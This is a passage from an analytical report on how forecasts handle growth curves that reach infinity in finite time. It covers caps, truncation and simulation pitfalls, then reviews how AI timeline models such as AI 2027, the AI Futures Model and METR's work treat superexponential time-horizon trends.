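Values far below H hardly change, while an infinite Z becomes H. They prefer this to a sharp cut, which makes the probability density stop suddenly. In the running example, with L at zero and H at a million, the transformation gives a mean of about 82,000, close to the 84,700 from the ordinary cap.

Discarding futures that exceed the cap gives a very different answer from setting them to the cap, because discarding changes the forecaster's beliefs. With a cap of a million, it rules out every singular date before year 12.58, although the forecaster gave those dates a 7.6% chance. If the forecaster thinks growth would stop at the cap, the average should include those futures at the cap's value.

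### A physical limit, or a limit of the model

The best reason for a particular cap is a known physical limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates one for the energy efficiency of computing. Landauer's limit, a result from thermodynamics, allows at most 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. If a basic arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, a computer can do at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's hardware does about 10^13, so efficiency could improve by a factor of roughly 3 million before reaching the limit.

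If y in the running example were energy efficiency, a cap of 3 million would give a mean of about 230,000. But Landauer's limit doesn't apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits. If reversible computing works and raises the cap tenfold, the mean becomes about 2 million. A forecaster who relies on the physical limit therefore also needs a view on reversible computing.

Where no physical limit is known, the forecaster can name a level above which the curve no longer applies. With that level set at a million, the year-10 forecast becomes a 7.6% chance of leaving the model's range and a 92.4% chance of staying within it. The mean within the range is 9,600 (last column of the table). There is no overall mean, because the forecast doesn't cover what happens above a million. Anyone who needs one still has to assign a value to the outcomes in that 7.6%.

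### Conditioning on no explosion

Another option is to keep only the futures in which growth doesn't reach infinity before the forecast date. The mean in year 10 is still infinite because of the surviving draws. This option also makes the candidates' weights depend on the forecast date. The singular curve makes up only 5.3% of the remaining forecast in year 10 and none of it by year 15, without any new evidence against it.

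Roodman's preferred model gives output only about a 10^(−69) chance of never reaching infinity. If a forecaster gives that model a 10% weight and then conditions on output never exploding, the weight falls to about 10^(−70), which effectively removes the model from the average. Removing it would also exclude a possibility Roodman takes seriously, that output stays finite but still increases greatly, most plausibly because of AI.

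### Handing over to another model

A forecaster can also stop using the singular curve at a milestone it passes before reaching infinity. The AI Futures Project's model extrapolates a time-horizon trend that is expected to reach infinity, but only up to a horizon that the forecasters guess would be enough for an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. From there, other parts of the model determine progress, which eventually levels off at the limits of intelligence.

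The second model matters as much as the milestone. Suppose the forecast in the running example switches from the singular curve to an exponential when y reaches a million, and the exponential keeps the growth rate reached at that point. If the singular date is year 10, the switch happens in year 8.6, with y doubling every seven weeks. By year 10, y is about a billion, which seems a reasonable replacement for infinity.

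But if the singular date is year 5, the handover comes in year 4.9, when y is doubling about once a week. Five more years at that pace bring y to about 10^89. Such early dates make the overall mean for year 10 about 10^84, which is finite but useless. The second model therefore needs its own ceiling, or at least a limit on its growth rate.

### A curve that bends

Instead of stopping the curve at a chosen level, a forecaster can replace it with one that follows the hyperbola at first and then turns away from it. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, does this for world population. Yakovenko finds that population from 1700 to 2000 follows a hyperbola with a singular date of 2030. Because population can't become infinite, the proposed replacement near that date is

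N = C/√((tc − t)² + τ²)

where N is population, C is 263 billion person-years and τ is a cutoff time of 32 years. If τ were zero, this would be the hyperbola. With τ above zero, population peaks at C/τ, or 8.23 billion, in 2030. It then falls symmetrically, to 5.82 billion in 2062.

Yakovenko fits a different bending curve, the arccotangent, to the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. That curve rises at an increasing rate until its steepest point, then levels off. With a cutoff time of 40 years, it implies that the annual increase in carbon dioxide peaks in 2030, though the level continues to rise afterward.

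In 1996, Sergei Kapitza proposed using the arccotangent to model population. That curve implies that the yearly increase in population should be largest at the singular date. Kapitza put this peak around 2007 and later revised it to 2000. Yakovenko rejects the proposal because the hyperbola fitted to earlier data has its singular date in 2030, decades after the yearly increase began to fall.

Yakovenko's curve fits population well from 1700 to 2023. On the pure hyperbola, population would have been about 37 billion in 2023, compared with 8.06 billion in Yakovenko's data. But the peak of Yakovenko's curve already looks too low, because TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (October 2026) put world population at about 8.3 billion. Some of the gap may arise because Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than those of the United Nations.

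The UN expects a much later and higher peak, with population reaching 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at about 80%, up from around 30% a decade earlier. Yakovenko accepts that the decline could start a decade or two after 2030 and considers such a delay tiny on the scale of human history, but it matters a great deal for a forecast of 2060.

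Yakovenko also gives a reason for the size of τ. On the curve, the growth time (the reciprocal of the growth rate) never falls below 2τ, or 64 years. Yakovenko argues that population can't grow on a timescale much shorter than a human life. This explains why the cutoff should be roughly that size, but it doesn't determine the peak. If C stayed the same and the shortest growth time were 50 years, population would peak at 10.5 billion. If it were 80 years, the peak would be 6.6 billion, which the world passed long ago.

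The mean can be infinite even if the curve bends smoothly to a finite peak. If the forecaster is unsure of τ and gives positive probability density to values down to zero, the peak C/τ has a tail index of 1, so its mean is infinite. To avoid this, the forecaster has to rule out very small values of τ, which caps the peak.

### Whether the cap decides the answer

The argument for truncating is that most real quantities have limits. Taleb and Cirillo's examples include war casualties, which can't exceed the world's population, and a firm's losses, which can't exceed its capitalization. If the limit is far above anything observed, the data can look as if they come from a distribution with an infinite mean. But the limit makes the true mean finite, and Taleb and Cirillo show how to calculate it from the fitted tail and the limit.

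Capping the forecast works best when the limit is known and no outcome is infinite. If every outcome is finite and the tail index a is below 1, the mean under a high cap M grows roughly as M^(1−a). With a = 0.5, doubling the cap raises the mean by only about 41%, so even a rough estimate of the limit is useful. In the running example, however, doubling the cap nearly doubles the mean.

The main objection is that a forecaster often can't justify the limit, and the choice of limit then determines the answer without appearing to. Data on past growth rarely help. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) describes a test for truncation that assumes there is no upper limit and looks for evidence against this. Insurers can often get the limit from the terms of a policy or the value of a building. But for a growing quantity, every observation may lie far below the limit, and Taleb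 and Cirillo point out that the bounded and unbounded tails are then nearly indistinguishable.

The ceiling on software in Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion came largely from interviews in which people guessed how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain. In an online discussion, the author agreed that the ceiling was much more uncertain than the simulations allowed. A wider range would have put more probability on very dramatic explosions. The author didn't consider this a flaw in the model, because the limits of software are that uncertain. That is a fair defense of including a ceiling, but the published probabilities for the largest gains still depend on the narrower range.

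Another limitation is that a cap leaves the forecast below it unchanged. *Further Developments on Stochastic Dominance for Convex Combinations of Infinite-Mean Random Variables* (2025) studies portfolios of losses so heavy-tailed that diversification increases the chance of a large loss. The paper notes that real risks often have natural limits and that capped losses have finite means. But if the cap is high enough, diversification still increases the chance of exceeding any level within a wide range. Methods designed for ordinary distributions may therefore fail even when the mean is finite.

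Showing the mean for several caps answers much of the objection, because readers can see how much the result depends on the cap. It also distinguishes between two cases in which the uncapped mean is infinite. For the exponential alone, with its variance estimated from ten past observations, raising the cap from a million to a billion changes the mean by only about 1%, so a forecaster could report the capped mean with some confidence. For the mixture, the same change multiplies the mean by nearly 700, so a single figure would be misleading however carefully the forecaster had chosen the cap.

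### Cuts made by software

A program can also truncate a forecast without anyone intending it, for example through overflow. The usual 64-bit format for decimal numbers stores values up to about 1.8 × 10^308, and anything larger becomes infinity. In the 32-bit format, the limit is about 3.4 × 10^38, and roughly one in 180,000 surviving draws of the singular curve would exceed it in year 10.

Programmers often replace infinite and invalid values before averaging. NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, has a function that by default replaces infinity with the largest storable number and invalid values with zero. With this replacement, the running example's 5% at infinity would make the mean about 9 × 10^306. This is an ordinary capped mean whose cap comes from the computer's number format.

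If the program instead applies the growth formula after the singular date, those draws usually come out as invalid values, or in plain Python as complex numbers. The same would happen with the curve in *AI 2027*. The same NumPy function would turn the invalid values into zeros, so the fastest-growing futures would count as having no output. Other software skips invalid values when it averages, which conditions the forecast on no explosion, and the forecaster may not know this has happened.

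Time steps can hide an infinity more completely, because they produce no strange values that would reveal it. At each step, a simple simulation multiplies the current growth rate by the length of the step and adds that much growth. The table shows what happens when the true value becomes infinite in year 10.

| Length of step | Simulated value in year 10 |
|---|---|
| One year | 1,400 |
| One month | about 40 million |
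| One day | about 4 × 10^15 |

When simulated in yearly steps, a curve that should be infinite ends only slightly above the exponential's 1,024. The simulation holds the growth rate constant during each step, which leaves out the acceleration within it.

An end date can bias results the other way. Suppose a forecaster simulates when y will pass a million, but stops every run at year 20 and drops those that haven't passed it. This removes nearly half of the exponential's runs and none of the singular curve's. The singular curve's share of the remaining runs rises from 10% to about 17%, and the average date falls from year 18.8 to about year 17.3.

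### An average that grows with the number of runs

Even without these problems, when a tail has an infinite mean, a simulation still returns a finite average, and that average tends to grow as the forecaster adds runs.

To see how fast, suppose n draws come from a tail with index B below 1, so that the chance of exceeding Y is roughly Y^(−B). The largest draw is typically near the level that one draw in n exceeds. Setting Y^(−B) equal to 1/n gives a level of n^(1/B). That draw makes up much of the total, and dividing by n gives an average that grows roughly as

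n^(1/B − 1)

With B at 0.55, ten times as many draws typically raise the average 6.6-fold. At 0.9, the increase is only about 29%, which a forecaster could easily mistake for noise. At the running example's index of 0.144, the increase is about 800,000-fold. In a single simulation, the running average drifts down for long stretches and then jumps when a draw sets a new record.

A very high cap doesn't fix this. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010), in *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world*, distinguish soft truncation, where the bound is too high for the sample to reach, from hard truncation, where many draws reach it. They find that much of the heavy-tailed behavior disappears only under hard truncation.

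In the running example, about one in 10,000 surviving draws of the singular curve exceeds 10^30. If the draws are capped at that level, their true mean is about 10^26. But a simulation of 1,000 draws usually contains none that reach the cap, and its average is typically around 10^21, which is too low by a factor of 100,000.

### Checking a simulation

Some checks need no special software:

- Count the runs that ended in infinity, an invalid value or an early stop, and report their share before averaging anything. In the running example, it should be about 5%.
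- Repeat the simulation with ten times as many runs, then with much shorter time steps, and then with a later end date. A reliable average should barely move.
- Vary the cap by a factor of 1,000 and publish the results together.

The forecaster can also estimate the tail index directly. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues propose a measure called Pareto k-hat in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2024), which estimates the reciprocal of the tail index from the largest draws and works for any simulated average. A value of 1 or more indicates that the mean is not finite. At 0.5 or more, k-hat indicates infinite variance, and the usual standard error understates the uncertainty.

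Stan's *Pareto diagnostics*, a guide from a statistical software project, tests the measure on 4,000 simulated draws from several distributions. One is the Cauchy distribution, which has no finite mean. The standard convergence checks showed no problem with the Cauchy draws, and the software reported a mean of 0.33 with a standard error of 1.5. But Pareto k-hat was 1.0, and a related check put the sample size needed for a trustworthy mean at infinity.

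With 400 draws, k-hat for the same distribution was 0.95, just below the warning level of 1. The estimated sample size was still about 2 × 10^18, so the second check would have given the forecaster a clear warning. Stan's guide also tries replacing the most extreme draws with values from a fitted tail, which helps when k-hat is below about 0.7 but doesn't help with the Cauchy mean.

These checks have to come before any cap, because capping makes the largest draws all equal and the tail then looks harmless. The infinite draws need separate treatment, because k-hat describes only the tail of the finite draws and doesn't reflect a 5% probability at infinity.

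A cut-off does no harm when the reported result lies well below it. One example is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a note that METR published in February 2026. In its model, f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and people work only on the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labor as it would without automation. That multiplier is 100 when f is 99% and rises without limit as f approaches 100%.

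The note states that its plotted trajectories stop at 99.9999% automation "for numerical stability". The multiplier is 1 million at that point. It never becomes infinite in the model, which assumes that automation approaches 100% without reaching it and leaves out superexponential growth in time horizons. METR's headline result is the median date of 99% automation, which would be the same if the trajectories stopped at 99.99%. An average of the multiplier would be much more sensitive to the cut-off. If 1% of trajectories had reached the cut-off by some date, they would add 10,000 to the average, and moving the cut-off to 99.99999% could raise that to as much as 100,000.

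## How do AI timeline forecasts handle curves that reach infinity?

The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave nearly half the weight to a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. Its forecasters still reported finite dates, because they asked when AI would pass a finite level of ability and stopped using the curve at that point. However, the curve strongly affected those dates.

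### The April 2025 mixture

The AI 2027 timelines model forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extends METR's trend in 80% time horizons. According to titotal, each forecaster gave roughly 40% weight to an exponential curve and roughly 40% to a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives the superexponential weight as 45%.

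The forecasters' best guess for the first doubling was 4.5 months. The second then takes 4.05 months, the third 3.65, and so on. The first n doublings together take

t = 4.5·(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45·(1 − 0.9^n)

months. As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks to zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The model starts in 2025 from a horizon of 15 minutes, which puts the singular date in late 2028 or 2029. Solving for n and doubling 15 minutes n times gives the horizon at time t:

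H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The power is ln(2)/ln(0.9), or about −6.58, so this is a singular curve from the growth equation with B = 1/6.58, or 0.152. In the running example, the curve that reaches infinity in year 10 has a similar B, 0.144.

The forecasters gave the first doubling time a log-normal distribution with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. The singular date is always ten times the first doubling time, so its 80% range is 25 to 90 months. Five years after the start, there is about a 70% chance that the curve has already reached infinity. The curve has a weight of 40% in the mixture, so the mixture puts about 28% of its probability at infinity for that date, and every percentile of the horizon above about the 72nd is infinite. Because a log-normal distribution allows arbitrarily short doubling times, there is some chance that the curve has reached infinity by any future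 date, so the mean horizon is infinite at every future date.

The published forecast gives a date for passing a threshold and includes none of this. Eli Lifland judged that a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. Once the horizon reaches the threshold, the forecasters switch to a different method. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach the threshold, using the best guess for the first doubling and counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

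| Starting horizon | Threshold | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 44.8 months |

The model then adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and shortens the wait to account for AI speeding up AI research.

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. Reaching it takes more than two years longer on the exponential curve, but less than eight months longer on the superexponential curve. So although nobody knows the threshold very precisely, a forecaster who gives the superexponential curve a large weight doesn't need to.

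### Complex numbers and nanoseconds

When titotal put the year 2030 into the formula, it gave a horizon of −2542 − 11372i hours. The curve reaches infinity before then, and the formula has no meaning past that point. titotal accepted that this doesn't make the curve invalid, since the forecasters could defend it as an approximation that they use only up to the threshold.

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, changed the starting horizon in the forecasters' simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is about 36 doublings lower and describes an AI with practically no ability. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, because the extra doublings added less than eight months on the singular curve. The median was 2035, because in the exponential runs each extra doubling took the same amount of time.

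No forecaster would change the starting horizon that much and leave everything else alone. If AI systems could only do 15-nanosecond tasks, there would be little reason to think that their horizons doubled every 4.5 months or that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. But the test does show that the time until the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time, divided by the fraction by which each doubling shortens. With 5% instead of 10%, it would be 90 months, and with 20% it would be 22.5. The original model allowed no uncertainty in that fraction, although Lifland added some in a later version.

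titotal also found the reasons for the 10% weak. The forecasters had suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. The arithmetic is consistent, because each step is about six doublings and 0.9^6 is 0.53. But titotal doubted the premise. An amateur with tutorials can often do a week's job, while a year's job may need someone with years of experience, and AI systems have far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

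The forecasters also argued that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this has the opposite effect, because a shrinking delay puts release dates closer together than the dates on which the models were ready, which makes progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

The third argument was the recent speedup in METR's data, where the doubling time was 3.5 months for 2024–2025, compared with seven months for 2019–2025. titotal replied that a speedup could equally be a one-time change to a faster exponential.

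### The reply and the dispute over the weight

The AI Futures Project disagreed with most of the critique but corrected several errors. One was a bug in the code that estimated how much AI was speeding up research, and fixing it alone moved the median nine months later. Together, the corrections (some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson) moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

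The forecasters conceded only that they had argued badly for the singular curve, and they now thought its weight should have been higher than 45%. Besides claiming that AI will eventually have infinite horizons, they argued that long tasks depend on a shared set of skills, such as planning and keeping a project on course. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks would draw on those skills more than going from one minute to two. An AI that acquired them would therefore improve at many long tasks at once, and later doublings would come faster.

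Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued that it would be unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. He also doubted that humans have general skills that let them handle projects of any length. The forecasters mostly agreed with Hilton about the data, which they thought did little to distinguish exponential from superexponential growth. They gave weight to the superexponential curve because of the conceptual arguments for it.

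The 5% reflects what the measurements can support without any feedback from AI research onto itself. The 45% also includes a judgment about how skills generalize, and anyone who rejects that judgment has little reason to keep the extra 40 percentage points. In a mixture, the choice between 5% and 45% changes the dates a great deal, though the mean horizon is infinite either way.

### An infinity at a finite amount of computing

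In December 2025 the forecasters replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive and then how the automation of research as a whole will proceed. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The model uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and other equations to calculate when a company will have that much.

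The doubling difficulty growth factor, d, sets the shape of the trend. Suppose the next doubling of the horizon takes one unit of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale of effective compute. The doubling after that takes d units, the next takes d², and so on. If d is 1, the horizon grows exponentially with progress. If d is below 1, each doubling takes less progress than the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite after 1/(1 − d) units. If d is above 1, each doubling takes more progress than the one before.

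This is the same geometric series as in the April 2025 model, with progress in place of months. Suppose an Automated Coder needs a horizon 12 doublings above today's. The progress required would be:

| Difficulty factor (d) | Progress needed for 12 doublings | Progress needed for an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.2 units | 10 units |
| 0.95 | 9.2 units | 20 units |
| 1 | 12 units | never |
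| 1.05 | 15.9 units | never |
| 1.1 | 21.4 units | never |

Effective compute now stays finite when the time horizon reaches infinity, so the model can continue past that point. But the forecast date still depends heavily on the difficulty factor. In a February 2026 research note for METR, Thomas Kwa reported that changing this factor could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The gap is wide partly because effective compute may grow more slowly in the 2030s, so a requirement twice as high can take much more than twice as long to meet. Kwa suspected that the time horizon was too poorly defined to estimate the factor precisely.

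The model's dates for full automation of coding were also about three to five years later than its predecessor's. The AI Futures Project attributed most of the change to a better treatment of how AI speeds up research, and less to new data. Lifland then adjusted the output by hand, moving the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90% quantile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to account for possible mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data, which the model left out. A similar adjustment to the April 2025 model, from December 2028 to 2030, had looked right in hindsight.

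Such an adjustment acts like adding a candidate curve that has no equation, in which something unforeseen slows progress. Here it moved the late quantile by 23 years and the median by less than two years.

### A model without the curve

Kwa's own model leaves out time horizons altogether. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its main equation is

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

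where S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human labor, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labor and computing power, and β sets how quickly software improvements get harder to find. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.

The equation contains a feedback loop, because better software raises f and with it the labor multiplier 1/(1 − f). Whether the loop can reach infinity depends on the parameters. When f is close to 100%, 1/(1 − f) grows in proportion to S^v, where v measures how quickly progress turns into automation. If labor and computing power stay fixed, the equation then becomes the growth equation with

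B = αv − β

Kwa's ranges cap α at 0.35 and v at 0.67, and β is at least 0.3. The largest possible B is therefore about −0.07, so the software can't reach infinity in finite time. If β were 0.2, the same equation would reach infinity in finite time for some combinations of α and v. Ruling out such curves therefore depends on the range for β, which is an educated guess, like Kwa's other ranges.

The model still gives a median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research. This date is far less sensitive than the one Kwa criticized, and stays around 2034 even with β at 0.9. Most simulations show AI efficiency rising between a thousandfold and ten-million-fold by 2035. Kwa concluded that extremely powerful AI was likely within about a decade even if growth never became superexponential. Kwa thought the model probably could not be tested on data from before 2026, because AI had automated so little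 research by then.

### Fewer doublings to extrapolate

The AI Futures Project kept the trend that reaches infinity but changed its inputs as new models arrived. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 under Daniel Kokotajlo's settings and 4.5 under Lifland's. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

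By August the forecasters were looking for an alternative to time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on them had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear which finite horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder, and people disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend should be.

Their favorite replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

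The short distance makes this method less sensitive to the shape of the curve. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the wait would fall only from 21 months to 18. In the April 2025 model, Lifland's ten-year threshold was more than 16 doublings away, and the same assumption cut the wait from 73 months to 37.

The uncertainty moves to the starting value. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study whose results probably understated the true figure. In an internal survey at Anthropic, employees' answers averaged 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, the wait is 44 months for a starting uplift of 1.04 and 13 months for a starting uplift of 4. But better studies can narrow that range, whereas nobody can yet observe how hard it will be to go from one-year tasks to ten-year tasks.

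The forecasters added a third method based on AI companies' revenue. Each of them assigned weights to the three methods, and the model combined the results. All three gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The combined forecasts still had long tails:

| Forecaster | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
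| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. The three forecasters agree to within five months on the 10% quantile but differ by 40 years on the 90% quantile.

The August version also changed what happens after coding is automated. It took into account that a company has to train a model before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast growth less likely. This adds a delay to the feedback loop, and Ord, like Li and colleagues, identifies such delays as an obstacle to reaching infinity.

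### The surprise of November 2026

Less than three months later, a new estimate fell far out in the tail of these forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. Lifland and colleagues summarize it as estimating that progress was at about twice the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7.

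Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of theirs, had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high in November 2026. That figure was also about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

The forecasters responded by keeping the model's equations and parameter distributions but using only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate. In those histories, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone they now expect in 2027, was February 2027. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later because the histories that met both conditions were accelerating more slowly.

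Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if only the model's parameters were wrong. If its equations are wrong, the surviving histories may match the estimate for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error and reached no firm conclusion. The filter also treats 1.7 as an exact measurement. If the total speedup were 1.3 instead of 2, and AI accounted for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, the AI-driven part would be only about 1.23. Weighting each history by how well it fits METR's whole range would use the evidence better than keeping only those near 1.7.

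The evidence behind the estimate is also hard to check. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

The forecasters also drew on four estimates besides the filtered model. A linear extrapolation of AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 without any further acceleration. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI had automated gave late 2027, and an exponential in employees' self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. A toy model by Tom Davidson gave superintelligence in about a year, if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

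Most of these methods don't use a curve that reaches infinity, yet they agree to within about 18 months. As of April 2025, the exponential and superexponential curves reached Lifland's threshold three years apart. The shape of the curve matters less when the milestone is close, but it matters just as much for forecasts of what happens afterward.

### Abilities that are harder to measure

All the models that use time horizons depend on how long tasks take humans. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure". METR's updated tests include more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable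 Tasks* (2026).

Progress is easiest to measure in areas like coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning has also worked best in those areas. The new tests include tasks that require judgment. In one, METR's researchers scored evaluations designed by AI models and found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. AI research requires both judgment and the skills that a program can check, and a single trend line can't represent both.

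The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that equal multiples of human time are equally hard for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI improving at a constant pace would seem to speed up as its horizon crossed the flat stretch and slow down afterward. A forecaster with data only up to the end of that stretch could mistake the speedup for the start of a curve that reaches infinity in finite time.

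Errors in the level of the horizon matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks whose human time was a guess. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of four months, a shift of that size moves an exponential's threshold date by about five months. On the April 2025 superexponential curve, it moves Lifland's threshold date by about one month.

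ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias, which is more worrying for a singular curve. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, they finished sooner than the people who did the easier tasks would have. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the trend would be too slow at the top. Such a bias changes how the doubling time varies with the horizon, and that variation determines whether there is a singular date.

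Naam sees the opposite error in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in real work and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* curve was more than 110 times too high for both companies.

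A constant 33-fold gap would equal five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. On the April 2025 superexponential curve, it would delay Lifland's threshold by only about three months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either forecast implied. Slower growth on real tasks would suggest that the assumed doubling time is too short, and the time until a curve reaches infinity is proportional to its doubling time.

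## Can data show how much weight such a curve deserves?

Hilton would give a superexponential fit to METR's measurements a weight of no more than about 5%, while the AI Futures Project, looking at the same measurements, wanted more than 45%. Data can settle part of a dispute like this by distinguishing a singular curve from an exponential, sometimes years before the singular date, but they can't distinguish it from a curve that has accelerated in the same way so far and will bend away from it later.

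### Two curves through the same points

titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable parameters. One is a singular curve like the one in *AI 2027*. It starts in 2025 at a horizon of 9.5 minutes, the first doubling takes 0.3855 years, and each later doubling takes 8.38% less time than the one before. Its singular date is 0.3855/0.0838, or 4.6 years, after the start. The other curve, which titotal calls "quadexp", starts at the same horizon and has gone through 2.17t + 0.1t² doublings after t years. It accelerates too, but it is finite at every date.

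titotal found the difference in fit negligible. Over the six years before the start, the two curves never differ by more than about 15%. Afterward they separate:

| Years after the start | Singular curve | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 46 minutes |
| 2 | 15 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 3 | 680 hours | 27 hours |
| 4 | 1.6 million hours | 200 hours |
| 5 | infinite | 1,650 hours |

After one year the two curves differ by a factor of 1.4, and a single model slightly better or worse than the trend could hide that difference. After five years one curve is infinite and the other has reached a little over two months of nonstop work.

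More data would eventually separate these two curves. But a forecaster can always write down a third curve that follows the singular one exactly until today and then levels off. The third curve and the singular one assign the same probability to all observations so far, so past data can't change the odds between them. Those odds have to come from an argument about what drives the growth.

Early data are no better for locating the bend in an S-shaped curve. The AI 2027 forecasters also used such a curve, for scores on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning engineering. When titotal had a program fit the curve's ceiling to the data, the result was barely above the latest score. The forecasters had assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and reported that anything between 1.75 and 2.25 gave similar dates. All of those ceilings are above their target score of 1.5, which the curve would never reach if its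 ceiling were 1.4.

### How long an ideal observer has to wait

Li and colleagues calculated how soon an observer could tell a singular curve from an exponential under very favorable conditions. In their model, improvements arrive at random times. The observer watches from a known starting point, knows the initial pace, and sees exactly when each improvement arrives. Either the pace never changes, or each improvement raises the logarithm of the pace by a known amount ℓ, which is the growth exponent B times the logarithm of the factor by which one improvement multiplies capability. The observer decides between these two possibilities once, after a number of improvements fixed in advance.

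For small ℓ, keeping the chance of either mistake at 5% takes about

n = 3.19·ℓ^(−2/3)

improvements. The power comes from adding up evidence. After k improvements, the logarithm of the pace has risen by kℓ, and the next wait supplies evidence in proportion to the square of that, (kℓ)². Over n waits the total grows as ℓ²n³. A reliable decision needs a fixed total, so n³ has to grow as ℓ^(−2). If the acceleration per step is eight times weaker, the observer needs four times as many steps.

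The table uses their illustrative exponent of 0.39 again.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Growth by then | Expected time to the decision | Expected time left | Time left as a share of the initial wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 60% |
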